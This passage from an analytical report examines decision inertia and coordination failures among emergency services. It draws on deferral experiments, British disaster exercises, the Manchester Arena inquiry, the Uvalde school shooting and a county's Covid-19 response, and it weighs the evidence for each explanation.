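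The two studies conflict less than they seem to. Berens and Funke let people answer at their own pace and changed only the deadline in the story. They also point out that consumer researchers, including Dhar and Nowlis, often offered deferral and refusal as a single answer, which would hide a shift from "later" to "neither". Combining the answers can explain only part of the disagreement, because the share of people choosing either one still fell from 77% to 53% when the options were unattractive and all their features were known. The options also differed, since Dhar and Nowlis's participants could overlook good features that the options shared, whereas Berens and Funke's unattractive flats had no good features.

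Only Dhar and Nowlis directly tested options that share their good features and differ in their bad ones, and they found that time pressure did not make people less likely to put off choosing. Berens and Funke provide good evidence that people stop postponing when their options are about to expire, even if both are bad. A leader who wants to end a stall would therefore do better to point to a real loss that is about to happen than to just hurry everyone.

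Putting off a choice did not make people feel better. When both options were unattractive, participants who refused both rated their satisfaction with their own behaviour at 74 out of 100 on average, compared with 59 for those who chose one and 54 for those who deferred. But less confident people deferred more often, and they might have been dissatisfied whatever they did.

### What a scenario leaves out

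In these experiments, researchers can give hundreds of people the same incident and change one detail. They can also assign people to conditions at random, as in *The Effect of a 3-Minute Mindfulness Intervention*, where participants heard either a mindfulness exercise or an audiobook before five LUCIFER scenarios. A field exercise with several emergency services is far harder to repeat, and an early decision can change everything that follows. Berens and Funke could also ask participants whether they had put off a decision or rejected every option, while an observer in a control room may struggle to tell which a commander has done.

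The stakes in these experiments are imaginary. Berens and Funke suspect that people avoid decisions more in real life, and that some participants hid their wish to defer because it looks weak. The soldiers with tablets faced no inquiry if they chose badly. Shortland and colleagues did not measure accountability, but they think it explains why power might make people cautious. They cite an earlier counter-terrorism simulation in which accountability shifted people's aim from saving lives to protecting their own careers.

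The scenarios also leave out much of what soldiers say affected their real decisions. In the interviews for *Choice and Consequence*, Shortland and colleagues identified outside influences such as resources and political agendas, as well as the size and duration of the incident. A soldier answering scenarios on a tablet doesn't have to persuade another service or check whether anyone has carried out an order.

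Above all, delay has no consequences in the experiment. A participant who answers "later" moves on to the next vignette, and nobody else rents the flats in the meantime. That answer counts as one deferral, whether the person would have chosen the next morning or kept comparing the two flats until both were taken.

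## Two simulated disasters with British emergency services

A large exercise includes much of what a scenario on a tablet leaves out, but researchers have less control over it. Two British exercises, one simulating an air crash and the other a chemical attack, led researchers to different explanations of why emergency services stall when they have to act together.

### The air crash

Alison and colleagues studied a two-day training exercise in which two aeroplanes crashed over a city. One hit a block of flats and the other hit a power station, blacking out a large area. As the exercise went on, the 194 participants learned of toxic smoke over populated districts, failed metro lines and hospital generators running out of fuel. They came from 14 agencies that might all have to respond to a real incident of this kind. Only 38 were in the police, fire and ambulance teams. Most of the others worked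 in transport, health, utilities, government or the media, or belonged to a joint command group.

The trainers used Hydra, a system that puts teams in separate rooms and feeds them video, audio and printed messages. Each agency's supporting staff had their own room. The agencies' most senior commanders, called "gold" commanders in Britain, shared another room and were supposed to set the overall aims. Participants could contact people outside their room only by typing a message to a control room, where 29 trainers and advisers answered it or passed it on. The first day ran from 8 am to 10 pm and covered two simulated days of the response. The second day lasted four hours and covered the start of the recovery.

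Participants labelled each message they typed as a request for information, a decision or an action, and the researchers recorded whether it concerned the sender's own agency or another. For example, a fire officer's question about how much foam was left was a within-agency message, while a police officer's message arranging a triage site with the ambulance service was a between-agency one. On average, an agency sent 68 within-agency messages and 33 between-agency messages. More than half of all messages sought information, and only about one in six concerned an action.

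These figures don't include conversations inside a room. This omission matters most for the gold commanders, who sat with their counterparts from other agencies and could settle questions by talking.

Sending many messages within one agency is not a failing if the problem concerns only that agency. Alison and colleagues therefore asked five experts who had not taken part to review the timeline afterwards and identify the issues that required agencies to talk to one another. The experts were three senior police officers, a chief fire officer and someone who had served in the military. Four of the five had to agree for an issue to count as critical, and six issues did.

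### Six issues and three barriers

The researchers expected agencies to communicate less with one another when a decision had no deadline, when it involved more than two agencies, and when the gold commanders had set no clear goal. They called these conditions barriers. Without a clear common goal, each agency might fall back on its own goal.

The table gives the six issues, with the number of agencies that the experts thought each one should involve.

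| Issue | No deadline | More than two agencies | No clear strategic goal | Messages within agencies | Messages between agencies | Share between agencies |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Coordinating resources | Yes | Yes (5) | Yes | 34 | 8 | 19% |
| Casualty triage | Yes | Yes (3) | Yes | 14 | 10 | 42% |
| Failure of radio channels | No | Yes (4) | Yes | 4 | 4 | 50% |
| Location of a reception centre | Yes | No (2) | No | 9 | 13 | 59% |
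| Emergency evacuation | No | Yes (4) | Yes | 8 | 12 | 60% |
| Handover of control to the local authority | Yes | No (2) | No | 4 | 14 | 78% |

On the two issues with all three barriers, most messages were requests for information within a single agency. Ambulance staff asked how their service was coping with its ordinary work, and fire staff asked whether their service needed to order more foam. According to Alison and colleagues, the agencies gathered information about casualties but failed to coordinate their efforts at the scene.

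The agencies handled the reception centre better. The gold commanders agreed to open a centre for people affected by the crash and told the local authority to organise it. Local authority staff were soon looking for places where people could leave flowers, and a larger share of the messages concerned actions. Alison and colleagues concluded that the three barriers together lead agencies to ask redundant questions about their own affairs, which results in decision inertia.

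### Testing the three barriers

That conclusion is based on six issues and 134 messages, about a tenth of all the messages in the exercise. The researchers defined success on an issue as more than half of its messages going between agencies. They counted the radio failure as a success, although only eight messages concerned it and just four of those went between agencies. By their definition, three issues failed, including one with only two barriers.

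Alison and colleagues also calculated a correlation of −0.542 between the number of barriers and the number of messages between agencies. The p-value was 0.266, which means that chance alone would produce a correlation at least this strong about 27% of the time. The *share* of messages that were between agencies is more strongly correlated with the number of barriers (−0.86, with a p-value of about 0.03, calculated from the table).

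The two results differ mainly because of the messages that agencies sent about themselves, especially the 34 about resources. Agencies exchanged twice as many messages about resources as about the radio failure, but they also asked many more questions internally. Some of those questions were necessary, because a fire service has to find out how much foam it has before it can tell the others how much it can spare.

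A larger problem is that two of the barriers always occurred together. Every issue that involved more than two agencies also lacked a clear goal, and both issues that involved only two agencies had a clear goal. The exercise therefore cannot separate the effect of involving more agencies from the effect of lacking a clear goal. Only three of the eight possible combinations of the three barriers occurred.

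The comparison is slightly better for deadlines, because four of the issues all involved several agencies and had no clear goal. Messages between agencies made up 19% and 42% of the total for the two issues without a deadline, and 50% and 60% for the two with one. The researchers expected this pattern, but the handover of control had the highest share of any issue, and it had no deadline.

The researchers' coding of triage as having no deadline is also debatable. They chose it because triage was a continuing task with no set time for a final decision. But injured people can die while others decide whom to treat first, so the options were still expiring. The students in Berens and Funke's experiments almost entirely stopped deferring once their options were about to expire, though they had been told so explicitly.

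The timing of events weakens the evidence on goals. The gold commanders sent their message that the local authority now had the lead only at the very end of the response phase. By then the local authority had already called a recovery meeting and begun planning for the handover, in keeping with its usual role, so the message cannot explain that planning.

For the reception centre, the gold commanders stated a goal and also named the agency responsible. In the volunteer's dilemma, naming the caller in advance stops people waiting for someone else to call, even if nobody's goals change. Clear responsibility could therefore explain the good performance on both issues, and so could the smaller number of parties.

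Finally, the researchers counted messages but did not measure inertia itself. They did not time the decisions, check whether the information participants sought could have changed them, or ask participants how bad the options seemed. Several of the issues were also not obviously least-worst choices. For example, finding a site for a reception centre may be difficult even when some sites would do no harm.

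The evacuation comes closest to a least-worst choice, since the agencies had to decide whether to move residents and responders away from smoke that might be toxic. Most messages about it went between agencies, so it passed the researchers' test. But the gold commanders asked for updates on the smoke instead of setting an aim, and Alison and colleagues judged that all this communication did not lead to action.

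Alison and colleagues are inconsistent about what they have shown. In their advice to practitioners, they say that the barriers cause decision inertia, but in their discussion they concede that they cannot draw a causal conclusion about time demands. They thought the number of agencies and the duration of an issue were hard to influence, so they concentrated on setting goals. The British Psychological Society, in a digest of the study, suggested that artificial deadlines might also help. CREST, a British research centre on security threats, also recommends clear goals and deadlines, but warns that severe time pressure can leave commanders with a poor grasp of the problem. The air crash exercise provides little support for the advice about deadlines, though these recommendations may well be good.

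### Why study an exercise at all?

Alison and colleagues accept many of the objections. They acknowledge that a single exercise gave them little statistical power, and that researchers who keep returning to the same data may find the explanation they hoped for. They also suspect that participants typed so many questions partly because they saw the message system as a tool for asking questions.

They defend the method by pointing to a weakness of laboratory experiments. An experimenter usually presents a choice and waits for an answer, which pressures the participant to give one. If the participant doesn't answer, the experimenter tends to treat this as a lack of any effect. Studying failures to act requires a setting in which people can fail to act, such as a crowded exercise.

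Researchers working in realistic settings can also notice things they were not looking for. The psychologist Gary Klein interviewed experienced firefighters and found that they tended to consider one option at a time and take the first that seemed good enough, rather than compare several. Alison and colleagues say they came to study inertia in a similar way, after more than 15 years of watching experienced commanders fail to act. They propose that other researchers judge such work by whether its conclusions are credible and transfer to other settings, since it can never be as objective as an experiment.

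This is a good argument for using exercises to discover possible causes, but those causes still need to be tested. To find out whether the three barriers matter in other settings, researchers would have to observe more incidents and decide beforehand which results would count against the hypothesis.

### One dilemma, thirteen teams

In *Offence or Defence?* (2017), Power and Alison gained some experimental control by running the same simulated incident with 13 teams. Each team managed the response to an attack by gunmen on a city-centre railway station. The teams contained 50 police, fire and ambulance commanders with an average of 24 years' service. Each team sat in one room, where a typist recorded every joint decision and its time. Sessions lasted 66 to 90 minutes.

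Late in the incident, the commanders faced a clearly least-worst choice. The gunmen had moved into the underground, people lay bleeding on the station concourse, and a fire had stretched the available crews. Under the services' procedures, only staff with special training and equipment could enter an area to which the gunmen might return. Other emergency workers, who had lifesaving skills but no protection against gunfire, were waiting outside. The commanders could let them volunteer to go in, which might get them killed, or keep them out while casualties died. The teams had no deadline and took between 2 and 36 minutes to record an answer.

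The air crash hypothesis has trouble explaining such a wide range. Every team had to reach agreement among three agencies without a deadline. The official guidance on joint working gave them only two broad common goals, to save life and to reduce harm. Every team therefore faced at least two of the barriers, and arguably all three, yet some decided almost at once. The three barriers may make a stall more likely, but they are not enough to cause one.

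Power and Alison looked for an explanation in the commanders' goals. After the session, the commanders listed their three main goals, which Power and Alison classed as "approach" goals, such as treating patients, or "avoid" goals, such as protecting emergency workers. Teams with mostly avoid goals spent 2 or 3 minutes on the choice about the volunteers, while teams with mostly approach goals spent between 5 and 36 minutes.

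Four of the five teams with a protective goal kept the volunteers out, which was the option that goal clearly favored. Of the seven teams more focused on achieving something positive, three sent the volunteers in and four did not. The goal of these seven teams did not determine the choice, because treating more patients meant risking more lives.

The reported significance tests greatly exaggerate the evidence because they counted commanders instead of teams, although all members of a team shared one decision time. The difference in speed is still unlikely to be luck. If only the twelve teams are counted, chance would separate the group of five from the group of seven this completely about once in 400 tries.

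Its cause is less certain. The commanders listed their goals after the exercise, so those who had just kept volunteers out of danger may have been more likely to remember safety as a priority. Protective teams also did not always decide faster. They took a median of 16 minutes to mark out the danger zones early in the incident, compared with 11 for the other teams.

The exercise had no correct answer, and a team with omission bias would quickly have kept the volunteers out too. Power and Alison recommend settling for the least-worst outcome in complex emergencies instead of trying to maximise gains, and CREST similarly advises preparing commanders to accept less-than-ideal outcomes. This advice may help people commit to a decision, but it doesn't help them identify the least bad option.

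The goals also differed between services. About 73% of the ambulance commanders' goals were approach goals, compared with just over half for the police and the fire service. Fire and ambulance commanders most often mentioned saving lives or treating patients, while police commanders most often mentioned finding or stopping the attackers. Yet the commanders tended to disagree with the statement that the agencies' goals were inconsistent. They apparently assumed that because they agreed on saving life, they also agreed on what to do.

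A shared goal as broad as "save life" can therefore hide a disagreement that a more specific goal would expose. Power and Alison suggest that commanders should instead spell out what each service is trying to do. In the air crash exercise, asking the agencies what they thought the common goal was might have been more informative than checking whether the gold commanders had stated one.

### A chemical attack at three sites

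Researchers could time delays directly in the chemical attack exercise. Waring, Alison and colleagues (2021) placed twelve observers at its three sites. The eight-hour exercise involved more than 150 emergency workers from five regions of the UK. Nobody told the agencies beforehand what kind of incident to expect or that it had three sites, so they had to work out for themselves that the sites were connected.

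At the first site, police interviewed three men, played by actors, whom they had arrested the previous evening on suspicion of planning an attack with the nerve agent sarin. The second site was a garage about 150 miles away, where a search revealed a makeshift laboratory. The third, about a mile from the garage, was a train stuck in a tunnel with more than 70 passengers on board. A fourth suspect on the train sprayed an unknown liquid at the first two firefighters who went to investigate.

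People at each site needed information from the other sites. For example, the interviewers might learn what the liquid was and how to treat people exposed to it, which would help the crews at the train. Fire service liaison officers with security clearance relayed all of this information between the sites by radio. An observer followed each officer and noted when the officer received information and when they passed it on.

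The planners and their expert advisers had worked out which relevant facts the responders could discover at each site. The table shows how many of these facts the responders found and how long the facts took on average to reach another site.

| Site | Facts available | Facts found | Average time to reach another site |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Police interviews | 25 | 14 | 45.5 minutes |
| Garage laboratory | 6 | 6 | 18.5 minutes |
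| Train | 7 | 5 | 25.5 minutes |

The overall average was 31.4 minutes. At a high enough concentration, sarin can paralyse or kill within about ten minutes. The liaison officers passed on nearly everything the responders had found, so the main problem was the delay.

The average is based on 20 recorded transfers. Six facts from the interviews, including the concentration of the sarin and the treatment for exposure, each took 49 minutes to reach the train, so they were probably passed on together. If those six count as a single transfer, the overall average falls to 25.5 minutes, which is still a long time for people trapped with a nerve agent. Some facts took three minutes or less, so the average reflects a few long delays more than a uniformly slow system.

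The researchers suggest that the interviewers were slower because they knew less about what front-line crews needed. Many of the responders at the garage and the train had trained or worked at real incidents together. Secrecy is another possible reason, because commanding officers often told the liaison officers what they were allowed to share. After the exercise, the researchers interviewed five people at the train and one at the garage, but nobody at the police interview site, where people had held on to the information longest.

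Responders did not always welcome more information. One police officer complained of a "vomit of information", and responders described conflicting reports at the start of the incident. Instead of radioing a long list of chemicals, a responder at the garage told his colleagues only what someone could make from those chemicals. That probably helped the crews more than a complete list would have.

### Crews with a plan and no way in

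The recorded clock times show how long the response at the train took.

| Event | Time | Minutes after the attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Attack on the train | 12.10 pm | 0 |
| Police arrive | 12.45 pm | 35 |
| Ambulance crews arrive | 12.48 pm | 38 |
| Police launch their operation | 1.36 pm | 86 |
| Ambulance crews launch theirs | 1.56 pm | 106 |

The police therefore started their operation 51 minutes after arriving, and the ambulance crews started theirs 68 minutes after arriving. The researchers report that fire and ambulance crews could not enter the train until more than 90 minutes after reaching the scene, though that figure seems to fit the fire crews, who got there first, better than the ambulance crews. Throughout the wait, the passengers had no way to communicate with the emergency services.

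Both services already had plans for rescuing, treating and decontaminating the passengers, but could not carry them out safely while a man was still attacking people on the train. Only the police could arrest him. After the arrest, the crews emptied the train and decontaminated the remaining passengers in less than half an hour, far less time than they had spent waiting to start.

The police commander had reason to hesitate. Interviewers 150 miles away had heard about a fourth suspect who had not been found, but the commander could not tell whether he was the man on the train. If he was, all the known suspects were accounted for, but otherwise another attacker might be at large and there might be more devices to find. The answer affected how the commander assessed the threat, and therefore the legal powers, force and protective equipment that officers could use.

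Some of that information was unlikely to arrive in time to help. The commander later explained that the police could not confirm the man's identity until he had gone through decontamination, after the arrest. A description from the interviewers might have reduced the doubt earlier, but waiting for certainty would have delayed the arrest indefinitely.

Interviewers were slow to share what they knew, so the police took longer to form a plan and make the arrest. The late arrest held up the fire and ambulance crews, who understood the situation well enough to act. The observers' notes and the responders' accounts support each step of this explanation, although nobody reran the exercise with information shared faster to see how much sooner the arrest would have come.

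Other delays arose because the services tried to decide together. Radios from different regions were incompatible, so some agencies had to use runners to carry messages. One responder said the group was ready to make a joint decision, but the ambulance representatives had left and everyone had to wait for them to return. Things improved when the commanders gathered in a minibus, where they could all hear the same briefing. When every service must agree, one absent service can delay a decision even if nobody objects to the plan.

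The researchers had no agreed standard for how quickly the services should have acted, and the exercise may have made some delays worse. It brought together crews from five regions, which exposed radio problems that might not have occurred in a local incident. The police also depended on how much the actors playing the suspects revealed, and 11 of the 25 facts at that site never came out. Even so, the other services normally depend on the police to make the scene safe in an attack, and the inquiry into the Manchester Arena bombing found that failures in how the services worked together contributed to loss of life.

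### Turning inward and being blocked

In the air crash exercise, agencies asked for more information about their own affairs when the experts thought they should have been agreeing on action with other agencies. Later observations give this explanation some support. Waring, Moran and Page (2020), in *Decision-making in multiagency multiteam systems operating in extreme environments*, studied two live disaster exercises and found that discussions between agencies often went back to gathering information instead of moving on to action. At other times, responders went straight from information to action without forming a plan. Getting a group to stop asking questions is therefore not enough, because it may then act without a plan.

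Philpot, Levine and colleagues (2025), in *Observing Interoperability*, analysed five videos and 102 still images from meetings at a large training exercise. Police, fire and ambulance staff tended to cluster with their own service. When people mentioned goals, participants were less likely to favour their own colleagues in listening and speaking. Staff from different services mixed more physically when there were signs of a shared identity, but they did not talk to each other significantly more.

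This is modest evidence that talking about goals helps, because the researchers did not decide which meetings would discuss them. The exercise studies are also less independent than they may seem, because they share authors. Alison co-wrote the studies of the air crash, the station attack and the chemical attack, and Power co-wrote the air crash, station attack and video studies.

The fire and ambulance crews at the train, by contrast, were *blocked*, because their next step depended on a decision that another service had not finished making. They did not need more information, a clearer goal or more willingness to act. A deadline for the rescue would not have helped unless it also applied to the arrest, and encouraging the crews to be bolder might have sent them into the attacker's path.

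The fire and ambulance crews were waiting for the police to make the arrest, but the police were not waiting for them, so this was not a deadlock. That made the delay easier to fix in principle. Someone with an overview could have traced it to the arrest, and then to the missing information about the suspect. Meanwhile, the crews could have looked for useful work that did not depend on the police, such as finding a way to get instructions to the passengers.

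Turning inward and being blocked can make each other worse. While one service looks for more information, every service that depends on it has to wait, and the search does more harm when more people are waiting. A commander who considers only the delay to his own operation will tend to search for too long.

Counting messages would not reliably distinguish the two problems. A fire commander who repeatedly asks the police whether they have made the arrest is seeking information from another agency. In the air crash study, such messages would have raised the share of communication between agencies, and the researchers would have taken them as a sign that the services were working well together.

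## Manchester Arena, Robb Elementary School and the Covid-19 response

In the chemical-attack exercise, fire and ambulance crews waited for the police because a man on the train was still attacking people. In Manchester in 2017, the only attacker died in his own explosion, but the first fire engine still took more than two hours to arrive.

### Manchester: who was where

Salman Abedi detonated a bomb at 10.31 pm on 22 May 2017 in the City Room, a foyer of the Manchester Arena, as families were leaving a concert. He killed 22 people and physically injured 237 others. British Transport Police, Greater Manchester Police, the ambulance service and the fire service responded. A separate control centre sent out the fire engines.

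Lord Kerslake reviewed the response for the mayor of Greater Manchester in 2018, relying on people who chose to take part. The Manchester Arena Inquiry (2022), chaired by the retired judge Sir John Saunders, had legal powers to investigate and a police team that analysed hundreds of hours of recordings. The times below come from the inquiry's chronology.

| Time | Minutes after the explosion | Event |
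| --- | --- | --- |
| 10.32 pm | 1 | First police officer enters the City Room |
| 10.40 pm | 9 | Duty fire liaison officer sends crews to Philips Park Fire Station |
| 10.43 pm | 12 | Armed officers make a first check of the City Room |
| 10.47 pm | 16 | Police declare a possible moving gun attack |
| 10.53 pm | 22 | First paramedic enters the City Room |
| 11.15 pm | 44 | Two more paramedics enter |
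| 11.39 pm | 68 | Last living casualty leaves the City Room |
| 11.40 pm | 69 | Duty fire liaison officer reaches Philips Park |
| 12.15 am | 104 | A fire officer at police headquarters learns of the declaration |
| 12.36 am | 125 | First fire engine reaches the Arena complex |

Only those three paramedics went into the City Room to treat the injured. Nobody brought stretchers from the ambulances, so police officers, Arena staff and members of the public carried people out on advertising hoardings, crowd barriers and tables. Fire crews have suitable stretchers and are trained for this work, but they arrived almost an hour after the last living casualty had left the room.

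### Why the fire engines drove away

The fire control centre alerted Manchester Central Fire Station at 10.38 pm. Ambulances later drove from the station to the Arena in about two minutes. But the control centre then rang Andrew Berry, the duty *national interagency liaison officer*, a fire officer trained to work with the police on incidents such as terrorist attacks. He told the control centre to gather the crews at Philips Park, about three miles from the Arena, so the nearest fire engines drove away from the Arena.

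According to Kerslake's review, Berry feared gunmen might be at large. He wanted information from the police duty officer before committing anyone, but could not get through by phone. He reached Philips Park himself an hour after the first call. Meanwhile, senior fire officers were calling one another on mobile phones, and they later remembered those conversations differently. At 11.45 pm one of them told Berry that he was taking over as incident commander.

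The other services had chosen different meeting points. British Transport Police named a car park, and Greater Manchester Police directed ambulances to Hunts Bank, a street beside the Arena. The ambulance service chose Manchester Central Fire Station, so ambulances gathered there just after the fire engines had left. Within about eleven minutes the services had picked four different places. Using any one of them would probably have been better than using all four, and if the services had agreed on one in advance, they would not have needed to discuss it during the response.

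Having several services caused part of the trouble, but paramedics within the ambulance service also disagreed about where to send ambulances. At 10.50 pm Patrick Ennis, the first paramedic to arrive, told his control room that all ambulances should come to Hunts Bank. In the same minute a more senior paramedic, who was still on his way, told the control room to keep using the fire station. The control room switched to Hunts Bank at 11 pm, and six ambulances left the fire station at 11.06 pm.

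### One choice seen from two places

Commanders could send in rescuers, who might be killed by a gunman or a second bomb, or hold them back, in which case injured people might die without treatment.

In the Manchester Arena Inquiry, Saunders concluded that some commanders were averse to risk on behalf of the people they would be sending. These commanders resemble the teams in the station-attack exercise that listed protective goals and kept volunteers outside. Saunders rejected the suggestion that the fire and ambulance crews themselves were too averse to risk. The firefighters who gave evidence were angry and ashamed at having missed the rescue, and he was satisfied that paramedics would have gone in if someone had asked them.

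The choice looked much easier from inside the City Room. Armed officers had quickly established that no gunman was there and were guarding the entrances. Inspector Michael Smith, who commanded Greater Manchester Police's officers on the ground, thought the room was safe enough for rescuers without special protection. The firearms officers and Ennis agreed, but nobody from any service asked Smith for his opinion.

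A commander several miles away therefore faced a least-worst choice that people in the room had largely resolved. Berry was seeking a fact that could have changed his decision, rather than reconsidering facts he already had, so it was sensible to wait for a few minutes. As the calls kept failing, waiting became harder to justify, as it did with the silent forecaster in the worked model, and he needed another way to reach somebody at the scene.

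### The declaration that nobody passed on

At 10.47 pm Inspector Dale Sexton, the police duty officer, declared Operation Plato, the agreed response to armed terrorists who move around attacking people. The Independent reported that he did so after mistaken accounts of gunshots, and that Saunders considered the declaration correct. Sexton was supposed to tell the other services, but a fire officer at police headquarters learned of the declaration 88 minutes later. In the same minute, another fire officer asked the fire control centre whether the police had declared Plato, and staff there told him they had not. The ambulance commander at the Arena did not find out until 12.54 am.

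According to The Sunday Post, Sexton told the hearings that he had deliberately kept quiet because he feared the declaration would hold fire and ambulance crews back. He had not mentioned this to Kerslake's review, and Saunders did not accept it, finding instead that Sexton was overburdened and had overlooked the task. Within nine minutes of the explosion, Sexton had become the force's tactical and strategic commander and had taken charge of the armed response at both levels. The police watchdog later decided to send prosecutors a file on Sexton's evidence (Mason, 2023, *IOPC to send file to CPS on Manchester bombing evidence*).

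If Saunders is right, the police had too few people at a crucial point, and a second officer working alongside Sexton could have made the calls. If Sexton is right, one service withheld information because it expected the others to be too cautious. The fire crews stayed away anyway, without knowing about Plato, and reached the Arena 21 minutes after one of their officers heard of it.

Other people could have caught the omission. Almost all the senior commanders told the Manchester Arena Inquiry that it was not their job to check their subordinates' work. Anyone could have asked where the fire service was, but most of the police and ambulance staff did not notice that it was missing. They were therefore not waiting for someone else to ask, as people do in the volunteer's dilemma. Greater Manchester Police did not ask for a fire liaison officer at its headquarters until 11.44 pm.

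### What faster entry could have changed

According to the journalist Ron Alalouff's summary of the official conclusion, better coordination and a less risk-averse approach to some decisions might have saved one and possibly two of the victims. Saunders thought that one of them, John Atkinson, would probably have survived with a better response. Atkinson spent 46 minutes in the City Room. Rescuers took another seven minutes to carry him to the treatment area on the station concourse, where he waited 26 minutes for an ambulance, which then stood for another ten minutes before leaving. Almost half of the delay came after he was out of the room. Sending crews in sooner would have shortened his time there and perhaps the carrying, but he would still have needed an ambulance ready to leave.

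All the services already wanted to save lives. A more specific goal, such as getting stretchers to the City Room by 11 pm, would at least have made someone ask who was bringing them. A deadline for the fire service might also have helped by forcing Berry to act on what he knew, but it could have led him to the wrong decision because the danger still looked real from Philips Park.

The number of parties plausibly mattered because each had its own meeting point and its own understanding of the threat. Under JESIP, the national principles for joint working, commanders should meet in one place or at least talk to one another. Saunders thought that doing so would have prevented many of the problems, but the strategic commanders did not all meet until 4.15 am. Sexton's overload explains the missing declaration just as well, regardless of how many services were involved. The fire service's chief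 apologised to the bereaved families in GMFRS's *Statement from Chief Fire Officer Dave Russel on the Manchester Arena Inquiry* and called the service's response "wholly inadequate and totally ineffective".

### Seventy-seven minutes at Robb Elementary

On 24 May 2022, a gunman entered Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas, at about 11.33 am and opened fire in two connected classrooms, where he killed 19 children and two teachers. The US Department of Justice's *Critical Incident Review* (2024) found that eleven officers from the school district and city police forces were inside the building within about three minutes. Some of them approached the classrooms, but they all fell back after the gunman fired and fragments hit two officers.

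Officers killed the gunman at about 12.50 pm, 77 minutes after he had entered. By then about 380 officers from 24 agencies had responded. Thirty-three children and three teachers, many of whom he had shot, had been trapped with him for more than an hour.

The school district's plan put its police chief, Pete Arredondo, in command of an incident like this. He went in without his radios and said afterwards that he had not considered himself the incident commander, though other officers assumed he was. Some who arrived later heard, wrongly, that he was in the room with the gunman. Nobody set up a command post that could correct such rumours or give everyone the same orders.

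Within minutes, the officers at Robb Elementary also switched from treating the gunman as an *active shooter* to treating him as a *barricaded subject*. An active shooter is killing or trying to kill people, and American police train to go straight towards him. A barricaded subject has shut himself in and is not an immediate threat to anyone else, so officers surround the place, evacuate the neighbours, try to negotiate and wait for specialists. At Robb Elementary, they emptied other classrooms, called to the gunman, and looked for shields and for keys to a door that, according to a Texas House of Representatives committee, was probably unlocked.

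All of this could feel like progress. In the worked model, treating the gunman as barricaded meant assuming that another minute's delay would do almost no harm, so almost any benefit seemed to justify waiting. Staying outside then seemed a careful way to avoid the danger of entering.

The officers had good evidence that this was wrong. At 11.48 am a school police officer told colleagues that his wife, a teacher in one of the two classrooms, had rung to say she had been shot. At about 12.10 pm a child in the same room called 911. The gunman fired four more shots at 12.21 pm, but officers didn't go in for almost another half an hour. The Justice Department counted at least ten events that should have made officers go in immediately, including six bursts of gunfire while police were present.

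### Was there a dilemma at all?

A critic could object that the officers at Uvalde did not face a least-worst choice. Since the Columbine High School shooting in 1999, American police have trained the first officers at a school shooting to find and stop the gunman, and to accept the danger to themselves. That training had settled the trade-off between officers' lives and children's lives years before Uvalde. On this view, the officers failed to do what their job required rather than struggled with a hard choice. The Justice Department's findings largely support this view.

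The objection is convincing about what the officers should have done, but it doesn't explain why so many of them didn't do it. They had just seen rifle fire come through a classroom wall and door. Arredondo told investigators the next day that he had prioritized evacuating the other classrooms to prevent more deaths, although he knew this went against his training. He expected that some of the people with the gunman were already dead. He was therefore weighing two groups of children against each other, and the rule he had learned was to go to the ones in most danger.

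His account also fits decision inertia badly. He seems to have decided early to contain the gunman and then kept to that decision as the evidence against it built up. That is closer to omission bias, or to the habit that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues call perseveration, than to endless deliberation. Other officers in the corridor may have held back for a different reason, since many were waiting for an order they believed someone else would give.

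Uvalde also shows how a rule fixed in advance can fail. The rule was to enter at once, but it applied only to an active shooter. Once officers called the gunman barricaded, they could wait without rejecting the rule. The Justice Department found that some of the school district's training had wrongly suggested that an active-shooter incident could turn into a barricade or hostage incident. It recommended that police never treat a gunman who can reach victims as barricaded. Officers can apply that rule by asking whether anyone is in the room with the gunman, which is easier than judging whether he has finished shooting.

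Most of the officers arrived after the first eleven had already stopped, so the size of the crowd does not explain why those eleven, who came from just two forces, stopped. Later arrivals could have prolonged the delay by assuming that so many colleagues must have a plan. They could also have ended it, as a small improvised team led by a Border Patrol tactical unit eventually did. The wrong label, the lack of a commander and fear of the rifle together explain the delay at least as well as the number of agencies does. A lack of shared purpose is a less plausible explanation, because everybody there wanted to save children.

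In 2024, prosecutors charged Arredondo and another school officer, Adrian Gonzales, with endangering children. A jury acquitted Gonzales in January 2026. That verdict concerned whether one man had committed a crime, so it does not contradict the finding that the response as a whole failed.

### A year of Covid-19 in one county

During the pandemic, British emergency services faced a problem that lasted months, which gave them time to meet, disagree and try again. *Group processes and interoperability* (Radburn, Stott and colleagues, 2022) followed one *local resilience forum*, in which the police, fire service, councils, health services and utilities of an English police area prepare for emergencies together. In a major incident, the most senior people from these organisations form a strategic coordinating group. The researchers interviewed two leading figures in the forum, a chief fire officer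 and the director of a civil contingencies unit, 19 times between March 2020 and February 2021. They also held three interviews with fire chiefs from elsewhere.

The interviews usually took place every two or three weeks, so they captured what the two officials thought before anyone knew how each problem would turn out. Witnesses at an inquiry can rarely provide such a record.

Radburn and colleagues think research on decision inertia focuses too much on the individual commander's mind. They start from the *social identity approach*, which holds that people define themselves partly by the groups they belong to and act accordingly. On this view, organisations should work together better when their members think of the whole partnership as "we". Unlike a superordinate goal, a shared identity changes whom the parties see as being on their side. Relations with more powerful groups, in this case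 central government, also matter.

Many of the failures in the study involved government overriding arrangements that local organisations had already made. The forum had set up a food distribution hub with eight district centres, each free to agree its own supply contracts. Government then took over the supply, several local contracts fell through, and the deliveries included 20-kilogram bags of rice that someone had to divide up for households. The forum also heard that its stock of protective equipment was not for the health service, allocated it to others, and then heard, within 36 hours of the first instruction, that it should be supplying dentists and family doctors.

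Testing went wrong in a similar way. The national care regulator told care homes to book tests through a government website. The website did not list the two large test sites in the area, so staff were offered appointments hundreds of miles away.

In each of these episodes, local leaders acted rather than wavering, and another body reversed or duplicated what they had done. This most closely resembles the control-room failure in which two parties issue conflicting orders.

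The partners coped better with disagreements among themselves. Early on, some members wanted to declare a major incident but keep a public health director as chair instead of handing over to the police, who they feared would give orders rather than consult. The group wrote down when the chair would change, and confirmed the current chair at every meeting. Later it built a dashboard, nicknamed the thermometer, that sorted areas into green, yellow and red, and the partners agreed what to do at each level. Both arrangements settled some questions in advance that the organisations would otherwise have had to argue about in each outbreak.

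Local knowledge proved valuable in August 2020, when hundreds of people visited a pub over three days and the pub took contact details from only four of them. National contact tracers could do little with so few details, but the local organisations appealed to the visitors through newspapers and social media and opened a test site next to the beer garden. More than 1,000 people came to the site in three days, while a large national test centre outside the town was running at 11% of capacity.

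### Shared identity or control over supplies?

These events fit the group-identity explanation, but they also fit a more ordinary one, which is that the local partners did well when they held the information, staff and money a task needed, and badly when government held them. National test data, for example, might record that someone was a factory worker without naming the factory, and a stronger group identity would not have helped local officials work out where to send a testing team. When the national data and testing proved inadequate, the councils spent heavily on a parallel system of their own.

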